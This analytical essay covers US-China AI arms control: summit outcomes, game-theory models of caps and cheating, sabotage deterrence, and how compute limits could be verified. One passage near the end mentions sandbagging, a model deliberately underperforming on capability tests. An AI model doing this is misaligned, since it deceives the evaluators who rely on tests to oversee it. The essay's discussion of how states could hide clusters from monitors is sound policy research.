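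The two accounts are compatible, since human control over all AI would include military AI, but only the American government has described a promise about military operations. By contrast, China confirmed the hotline in September within days of Bessent's announcement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

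The November round of the dialogue is also missing from both accounts of the summit, so the September session within the trade talks is the only one since 2024 that certainly took place.

Even as Bessent describes it, the military promise requires little. Few generals would want a machine to start a major operation without them, so both governments would probably keep humans involved without an agreement. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation. The governments would be tempted to break the promise during a war, if a faster automated response might win a battle, and an enemy could hardly tell from outside whether a person or a program had given the order. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is likewise easy to keep in peacetime, but it would be tempting to break in a war and hard to verify.

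### Who is ahead, and by how much?

A cap on AI itself would be a much deeper commitment, and the two governments would first have to agree on what each was giving up. They do not agree on how far ahead the United States is. In May Bessent said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" and that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead".

Fudan University compares this with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between competing answers. In January Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, described the leading Chinese models as "only a matter of months behind". But private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China. Votes on ordinary answers may hide a larger gap on difficult tasks, and much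 of that investment is for models that do not exist yet.

These forecasts affect which terms each side would accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race without limits would give the United States a payoff of 5 and China 3 if Washington's forecast is right, and each side 4 if Beijing's is right. A limit would save each side 1 on average. The table uses Grieco's formula, where k is the weight a government gives to the gap between its rival's payoff and its own.

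| Terms | United States gets | China gets | Washington accepts? | Beijing accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap | 5 | 5 | No, if k is above 0 | Yes |
| Freeze at present levels | 6 | 4 | Yes | No, if k is above 0 |
| Compromise | 5.5 | 4.5 | Yes, if k is at most 0.5 | Yes, if k is at most 0.5 |

The United States and China each reject terms that the other would accept. Washington rejects an equal cap because it expects to win a race without limits, and Beijing rejects a freeze because it expects to catch up. Moscow was also behind and expecting to catch up when it refused President Johnson's proposed missile freeze in 1964. A compromise is possible only if neither side cares too much about the gap between them.

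### What each side thinks a lead is worth

American officials talk as if k were large. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent has called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance". After Shenzhen, he argued that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems.

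Trump has also stated a milder condition. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Taken literally, this would allow an equal cap, which would not leave the United States behind. Trump's condition resembles Grieco's picture of states that mainly fear falling behind. Bessent's is stricter because it rules out any agreement that would let China catch up. A Chinese negotiator could not know which condition to satisfy.

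Beijing also sees a chance to get ahead. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society argues that Chinese leaders regard AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as an opportunity to leapfrog the United States. She expects them to write rules for agents while speeding up the technology's adoption.

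The United States can also hold China back without accepting any limit itself, by restricting exports of the chips needed to train and run the best AI models. In May it reportedly allowed about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, the second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. The dispute was still unresolved when the leaders parted, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

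Export controls make a treaty less attractive to Washington because they handicap its rival, which raises P, the value of a race, in the detection condition. They also give China something to demand in return for any limit. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether the two sides are sincere about AI talks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

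China's disadvantage in chips may be temporary. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, partly because their government does not want to depend on American suppliers, and Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025. But Bessent thinks China's chip industry is many years behind.

Each side also interprets the other's interest in talks as weakness. Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington called for talks because it fears losing its lead. Weisiger describes the same situation in nuclear diplomacy, where each leader has reason not to seem eager. That makes it much easier to propose an exchange of views than a limit.

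### Why a secret lead could be hard to punish

Cheating could be more rewarding in AI than it was with missiles. The detection condition assumes that a cheater who gets caught falls back to P once its rival starts building too. This is reasonable for missiles, since a hundred extra missiles do not help a country make the next hundred much faster. But AI can write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI, so a country with a head start may be able to extend it.

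Suppose two states each have an AI capability of 1 and agree to stop building. One cheats, and its secret work doubles its capability every six months. After a year it is at 4, and the honest state, still at 1, finds out and starts building at the same rate. A year later they are at 16 and 4, so the gap has grown from 3 to 12 even though the honest state is retaliating as hard as it can.

The cheater therefore gets more than P after its rival discovers the breach. The table shows how good detection must be when, as before, d is 0.9 and mutual restraint is worth 3.

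| Cheater's yearly payoff after discovery | Chance of detection needed if T is 5 | Chance of detection needed if T is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rival catches up at once) | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.22 | No chance is enough |
| 2.5 | 0.44 | No chance is enough |

If the cheater still gets 3 or more after discovery, it loses nothing by being caught, and even perfect yearly inspections would not deter it. A limit on AI would need inspectors who noticed a breach while the other side could still catch up.

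Recent experience suggests that leads in AI do not grow this way. American firms have had far more money than Chinese ones, yet the gap between their best models has narrowed. One reason is that followers can copy leaders, for example by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A White House memorandum this year accused groups based mainly in China of doing this in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

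However, this kind of copying depends on access to the stronger model. A state that broke a limit in secret would be unlikely to sell its model to the public, so its rival would have to steal the model or discover the same methods independently. Today's narrow gap is therefore weak evidence of how large a hidden gap could become. The doubling example is also extreme, because limited computing power, limited data and slow experiments could all hold the cheater back. The theory depends on whether a lead grows or shrinks once both sides are racing, and neither government can be sure before it signs which will happen.

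### Does a shared danger change the game?

Many people who worry about advanced AI reject the idea that rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Winning a race is worth much less if it could end in a catastrophe for both countries. Analysts told ABC News that an extinction event would devastate China and the United States along with everyone else, and that both also have reason to fear terrorist attacks carried out with AI.

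The original prisoner's dilemma can include this danger. Suppose that if anyone builds, each side faces an expected loss of 3.

| Outcome for one state | Without the danger | With the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Builds while the rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 1 | −2 |
| Holds back while the rival builds | 0 | −3 |

The shared danger makes the game a stag hunt, so neither side wants to cheat on a rival that is holding back. But a state that expects its rival to build should still build, because it faces the danger either way and building at least keeps it from being left behind. Distrust therefore still matters, and each state must be at least 50% sure that the other will hold back before holding back itself.

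The danger must be large enough that the expected loss exceeds 2, which is what a state gains by cheating in the original game. Otherwise, the prisoner's dilemma remains. Above 2, the necessary confidence falls as the loss rises, from 50% for a loss of 3 to 25% for a loss of 5 and 10% for a loss of 11.

A government's expected loss from a catastrophe is how bad it would be multiplied by how likely the government thinks it is. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 30, a government that puts its chance at 10% expects to lose 3 and wants mutual restraint, while one that puts it at 5% expects to lose 1.5 and still wants to cheat. A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic wrote in September that there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Two governments could agree on how bad that would be, but one could want restraint while the other wanted to cheat because it found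 the estimate a little too high.

One government's doubt about the danger is enough to lead both to build. If Beijing counts the loss as 3 and Washington counts it as 1, Washington does better by building, whether or not Beijing builds. Beijing can foresee this, so it builds too, although it believes in the danger. To prevent this, scientists' warnings would have to persuade both governments, and each would have to know that the other was persuaded.

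The example also assumes that one state building is as dangerous as two. If a race makes both sides careless, the loss might be 3 when one state builds and 5 when both do. Mutual building is then worth −4, which is worse than holding back alone, so a state should hold back no matter what its rival does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to this position in September when he wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown the same month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security, which is the kind of fear that prevents cooperation in a stag hunt.

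### Which danger do the governments believe in?

Neither government has described the danger in a way that clearly changes the incentive to compete. Bessent's main concern in May was that terrorists, criminals and other "non-state actors" might get hold of powerful models. That danger threatens both countries, but each can reduce it by guarding its own models and sharing warnings while it goes on building. This gives them reason to adopt common safety practices and an incident channel, which is roughly what they have agreed to pursue, but little reason to accept a cap.

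China's worry changed during the spring. Lee writes in DigiChina that officials first dismissed Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American firms would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. This danger falls only on the side without the tools, so it makes holding back alone more frightening. If holding back alone is worth −5 instead of −3 in the game with the shared danger, a state must be 75% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

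Xi's repeated demand that AI stay under human control reflects something closer to a fear that both countries could lose control of it. According to Xinhua, he also called for joint efforts against misuse at the White House in September, and said the two countries should draw on their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Xinhua reported that Trump called AI a matter of humanity's future and favoured continued dialogue. Only weeks earlier, however, Trump had played down the need to slow AI development.

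Concern for relative gains can keep two governments from limiting AI even when both believe in the shared danger. In the game with the danger, a state that builds alone gets 2 and its rival gets −3. By Grieco's formula, the state values this result at 2 + 5k, which exceeds the 3 it gets from mutual restraint when k is above 0.2. A president who thinks that whoever wins with AI wins everything may fear a catastrophe and still prefer to race. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

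### Could threats of sabotage replace a limit?

Fear of attack might stop an AI race even if trust and treaties cannot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw its rival rushing to achieve dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It might begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Knowing this, neither state would make the attempt.

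Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named the idea after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They argued that their version already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To keep the balance stable, they advised governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

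Sabotage would fix the weakness in ordinary punishment because it destroys the cheater's gain instead of trying to match it. Suppose a rival who discovers a secret project in time also has some chance of wrecking it before it yields anything, and builds from then on as before.

| Payoff for cheating (T) | Detection needed without sabotage | If sabotage works half the time | If sabotage always works |
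|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 41 | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | 0.68 |

The threat of sabotage helps most when states have the most to gain from cheating. But even flawless sabotage requires good detection, so the threat reduces the need for monitoring but cannot replace it. It could also make monitoring harder to arrange, because an inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces because of the same problem.

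Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme calls for an attack before any harm has happened. The scheme is closer to bombing a country's nuclear plants before that country has a weapon. A state may doubt that its rival would risk a war over a computer program, and a state that does expect sabotage has reason to strike first or hide its work.

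Jason Ross Arnold made a different objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A missile launch is unmistakable, but an attempt to gain AI dominance may look like ordinary commercial research until very late. A government could miss a real attempt or attack a harmless project by mistake. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, thinks the scheme could work only with earlier and clearer red lines. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that once AI is visibly improving itself, there may be too little time to intervene.

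Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the nuclear powers also lived with unclear red lines, and that a threat need not be certain to make a rival cautious. An uncertain threat does make a rival cautious when the danger of being caught is large compared with the prize. But the prize here might be lasting superiority, so a state could accept a good deal of risk to get it.

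The threat of sabotage would also affect the two countries unequally, because the leader has more to lose from it and the state that is behind has more reason to use it. Beijing could see sabotage as a way to hold back a rival it cannot yet match, and Washington might respond by protecting its data centres instead of slowing down. An agreement on which projects count as a dash for dominance might make the threats safer, but the two governments would then be negotiating something close to a limit.

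### Is American policy the simpler explanation?

Washington may simply dislike regulating AI. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". An administration that will not impose strict rules on its own companies has little reason to accept them in a treaty. Xi, meanwhile, has asked for safeguards at every summit since September, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented the White House meeting as a contrast between the two leaders' positions. In October, Xi's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...* (2026).

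This explanation accounts well for the timing. The 2024 dialogue lapsed when the administration changed, and a president who wanted an agreed limit could at least have asked for one. Washington may prefer a race over mutual restraint, a situation Oye calls Deadlock.

But the administration does control AI where it sees a danger from China. It pressed Anthropic to shut off worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. It was also discussing voluntary safety standards with American companies and considering restrictions on their use of Chinese models. Together with the export controls, these measures suggest that the government will intervene quite forcefully as long as doing so does not help China. Dislike of regulation is hard to separate from concern for relative gains, because Trump's main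 argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down.

The Biden administration was more willing to regulate AI and had ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, but its talks with China also produced only a meeting in Geneva and a statement on nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, since AI was less capable in 2024 and a cap seemed less urgent. Still, it suggests that a president who favoured regulation would face most of the same obstacles.

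China's good faith is equally untested. In their public remarks at these meetings, neither Xi nor Wang proposed a ceiling on training compute or on what models can do. A government gives up nothing by calling for human control, so by Kydd's reasoning a hostile state would call for it too. A country that is behind also has an interest in rules that slow the leader. Beijing may sincerely fear losing control of AI, or it may want American firms to wait while Chinese ones catch up, and its statements so far are consistent with either motive. Washington could learn more about Beijing's motive by proposing an equal cap than by holding another round of talks, but it would have to be willing to abide by the cap if China accepted.

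## Could limits on AI capabilities be checked?

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe predicted that attempts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They argued that military and civilian AI will look much alike from outside because they differ in their code, so inspectors would have to see how a system works. But armed forces and companies will use AI in so many products that even a limited look at one system's algorithms could reveal secrets about others, so governments would refuse inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even when people better understand what AI can do. They advise states to agree on rules for using AI rather than limits on developing it. A rival can then watch for the effects of a breach without visiting a laboratory, although it will learn of the breach only after the damage.

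Their prediction is about AI systems, but a treaty could limit the chips instead, and researchers who study how to verify AI agreements start there. Anyone can copy a model or an algorithm onto a disk, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from only a few factories. Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem by tracking uranium and plutonium.

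### Where are the chips?

A verifier needs to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. New chips are the easiest to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

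Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would identify most of these but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has confirmed the location of only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

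A count of a country's chips shows how much computing power it has, though little about any single model. Washington restricts chip exports to hold China back, and American officials could use a verified count of China's chips, including those made in Chinese factories, to judge how well the policy works. Beijing would have reason to hide a low figure, just as the British Admiralty wanted to hide its depleted stocks in 1932.

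Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking is technically sufficient today, but they do not examine the legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the two governments could not set up the tracking by themselves.

### What can satellites see?

An undeclared data centre may still be visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for such features. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

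Koopmanschap and Barten write that the clues disappear as sites shrink. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also help to find large sites but not small ones. A data centre uses a steady amount of power day and night, unlike an office, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Inspectors would also need the local power company to hand over its records. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which they thought was probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

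Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study by Clymer, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

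Satellites can observe data centres without the other side's permission or disclosures. But they can't show what a data centre is used for, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Satellites had a similar weakness in 1972, when they could show the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads.

### What happens inside a data centre?

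Governments could send inspectors to check compliance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that intrusive access has precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though no member has ever used this right.

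The difficulty with checking limits on AI capabilities is that inspectors would learn more than whether the limits were kept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold. The monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how the operator connects them, how busy they are and what the run consisted of. From the answers, a rival would also learn how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company trains its models.

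Most research on verification therefore tries to replace the inspector with a machine that reports less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three kinds of hardware for large sites:

- **Records on the chip.** The chip itself logs what it does, and software later checks the log. This gives the fullest picture, but both sides must trust the company that designed the chip. A Chinese inspector would have to trust Nvidia.
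- **Taps on the network.** A device copies the data that pass between chips and looks for work that the owner did not declare. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new equipment.
- **Power meters and reruns.** Sensors estimate how much computing a site has done, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on a separate, secure set of chips to see whether the results match.

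Baker and colleagues expect that a government that wants to cheat could get around all three of these until engineers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides would have to trust. This method does not help find undeclared chips.

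Power meters also have a margin of error, and at a large site a small error can hide enough computation to train a capable model. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If real work achieves 40% of that, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An unexplained 5% of that total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

People may notice violations that machines miss. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage as three more ways to catch a violation, and the only ones that states could use with little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret. If each member of a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that someone does is 63% with 200 staff but only 10% with 20. The detection condition requires 56% when T is 13. As AI takes over more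 of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and an AI system is unlikely to report it.

### Can a state prove compliance without showing its secrets?

The engineers who built the INF Treaty's sensor at the Votkinsk gate had the right idea, which was to measure one thing and hide the rest. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains how computers could do the same for AI:

1. While the chips are working, a device records a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can work out the data from it.
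2. The owner later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments guard.
3. A computer there recalculates the code to confirm that the data are genuine.
4. The computer runs the other side's tests and releases only the results, such as whether the run stayed under a cap.

The tests can stay secret too. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

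Parts of this already work. OpenMined, a nonprofit, ran a demonstration with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. The participants inspected a piece of code, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks that such methods, which rely on security features in recent Nvidia chips, are probably good enough for commercial models. But the companies that designed those features did not have to make them secure against break-ins by the United States or China.

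Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train one model across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties cover even secret military work.

Daley doubts that better technology will solve the verification problem. Even yes-or-no answers, if repeated often enough, can reveal how frequently a laboratory runs large experiments. A rival can also store the results and analyse them later with better AI, so the inspected state has to worry about what its answers will reveal in ten years. It may therefore share less, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more. Daley wants inspected states to be able to confirm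 for themselves what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that this is possible against a determined government.

### Why would a cap have to keep falling?

Even if the two governments agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations and everyone complied, the cap would allow more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, in two years a developer using the full 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would take about 36 times as many today, or 3.6 × 10²⁷. That is above all the ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten found in four proposed agreements, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

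To hold abilities steady, the cap would have to fall at the same speed. Smaller and smaller sites could then break it.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | A large data centre, visible from space |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | A site smaller than satellites reliably find |
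| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | A building with cooling like a hospital's |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | One or two shipping containers |

The number of H100s needed for a 90-day run drops below 10,000 after about eight months. A cheater willing to train for a year would need only about 7,900 even now. Harack and colleagues allow five years for building verification tools, and at this rate the 90-day run would by then need only four or five chips. The trend can't be trusted that far ahead, but it would have to slow a great deal before the problem went away.

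The starting point may already be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported this. A cap at 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these models. Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more.

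The same disclosure suggests that computing use is hard to estimate from a distance. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These were people who study the industry, looking at a company that sells its models openly. A government with spies would do better, but its rival would be trying to mislead it.

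McCandlish also said that Anthropic has proposed since June that American rules for large developers should apply from 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is for supervision, and is easier to lower than a threshold for a ban. A developer could reach it in 90 days with about 3,200 H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that some plans for safe AI development depend on watching every cluster large enough to matter, and that unwatched clusters may soon be that large.

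The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order both set thresholds for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that both relied on figures reported by the developers themselves, which no authority could independently check.

### Would efficiency keep improving under a cap?

The sixfold figure is an estimate from a period in which companies raced each other, and a cap might slow the research that produces the gains. Epoch AI explains that such estimates generally combine a measure of models' abilities with data on the computing used to train them, then separate the effect of more computing from that of better software. Companies usually keep the amount of computing secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they overestimated it more for the latest models than for earlier ones, the real rate of improvement was higher.

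Scher gives reasons to expect both outcomes. Researchers traced the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. Inspectors could not find every set of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ones to use. If a cap slowed the gains from sixfold to twofold a year, the number of H100s in the table would take about 20 months instead of eight to drop below 10,000.

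Scher proposes restricting the research as well. He lists 28 ways to verify such a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI that screens a company's code for forbidden experiments, sting operations and chips that run only approved models. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier today, so the group to watch is small. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, governments would be policing scientists' ideas, and the most useful tool, access to a company's code, would also expose the most secrets.

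A cap that ignores efficiency would also favour whichever side has better software. If one country's methods are a year ahead, it can do with 10²⁶ operations what its rival needs 6 × 10²⁶ to do. Equal caps on warheads never had this problem to the same degree. The advantage from better software gives each side another reason to keep its algorithms away from inspectors.

### Could a treaty limit what models can do?

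A limit on measured abilities would avoid the trouble with efficiency because it would apply however much computing a model had used. The parties might agree, for example, not to build a model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

An inspector can measure a model's abilities only after the developer has trained at least part of it, and by then a cheater could have copied it. Tests can also miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems. A developer could also hand over a weaker model and hide the stronger one, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips even under a limit on abilities.

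Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measurement taken earlier, during pretraining, when models learn to predict text. "Loss" measures how badly they do it. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could respect a limit on loss and still make a model much more capable afterwards.

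Reviews of Anthropic illustrate how hard it is to judge what AI can do, even when its developer is willing to help. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The group had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that a risk report by Anthropic relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including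 the company's internal tests of how well models do AI research.

METR does not build rival models, but a Chinese inspector would work for a government whose companies do. If Anthropic fears that facts in a public report could help its competitors, an American government would be unlikely to let Beijing's inspectors see the originals. Anthropic plans to give friendly reviewers more access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Their work could teach inspectors what to look for, even if a rival state would never get the same access.

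### Are limits on use easier?

Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour works best when a violation has visible effects. If a state used AI to shut down a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour would see that a ban on such attacks had been broken, though it might struggle to prove who did it. The rules for ships at sea worked partly because the other crew saw every breach.

Much of what governments want to control leaves no such trace. To check the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, inspectors would have to study the software in weapons and command posts, which is among the most secret things a state owns. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of work. They are much more hopeful about data centres, because these stay in one place and can be fitted with monitoring equipment.

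Limiting how AI is used, but not its capabilities, avoids the need for inspections only when violations are evident from their effects. For weapons, a limit on use may be harder to check than a limit on the computing power behind them.

### Which limits could rivals check now?

The answer depends on what a limit covers, and the limits that are easiest to check restrain AI the least.

| Limit | Could the United States and China check it now? | What would it expose? |
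|---|---|---|
| No data centres above a set size | Mostly, with satellites, if the size is well above 10 megawatts and nobody hides the site | Almost nothing new |
| A cap on each country's AI chips | Partly, because makers can track new chips but about a million old ones are missing | National computing power and the effect of export controls |
| A cap on training compute | Only at declared sites, and only with intrusive inspections | Training methods, military work and weak points in supply |
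| A ceiling on what models can do | No | The models themselves and possibly dangerous test material |
| Human control of military AI | No | Weapons software and command procedures |

A limit on the size of data centres would be most like the missile freeze of 1972, because satellites can do most of the checking. But large data centres also serve ordinary customers, so the limit would be expensive for the United States, where companies invest far more in AI. It would also restrain models only loosely. A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and a developer might train one model across several such sites.

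Deciding how much uncertainty to accept is partly a political choice. In the test-ban talks, opponents could raise the possibility of bombs hidden in giant caverns, and opponents of an AI cap will always be able to suggest another secret cluster. Daley expects some of these objections to reveal real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement. He recommends that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, as scientists did for two decades before the full nuclear test ban, though AI would require much shorter rounds.

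Daley's own example is less restrictive than a cap. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors check the declarations, but each could still build whatever it liked. This is a communication and transparency measure, yet it needs nearly the same monitoring as a cap, including some way to find hidden sites. States would be less tempted to cheat than under a cap, because a state that may train a model openly gains only surprise by training it in secret. As with nuclear tests in space after 1963, a modest chance of discovery might be enough to deter cheating. Daley accepts that the bargain fails if either side expects a large lead in AI to last, since the leader would not want to warn its rival.
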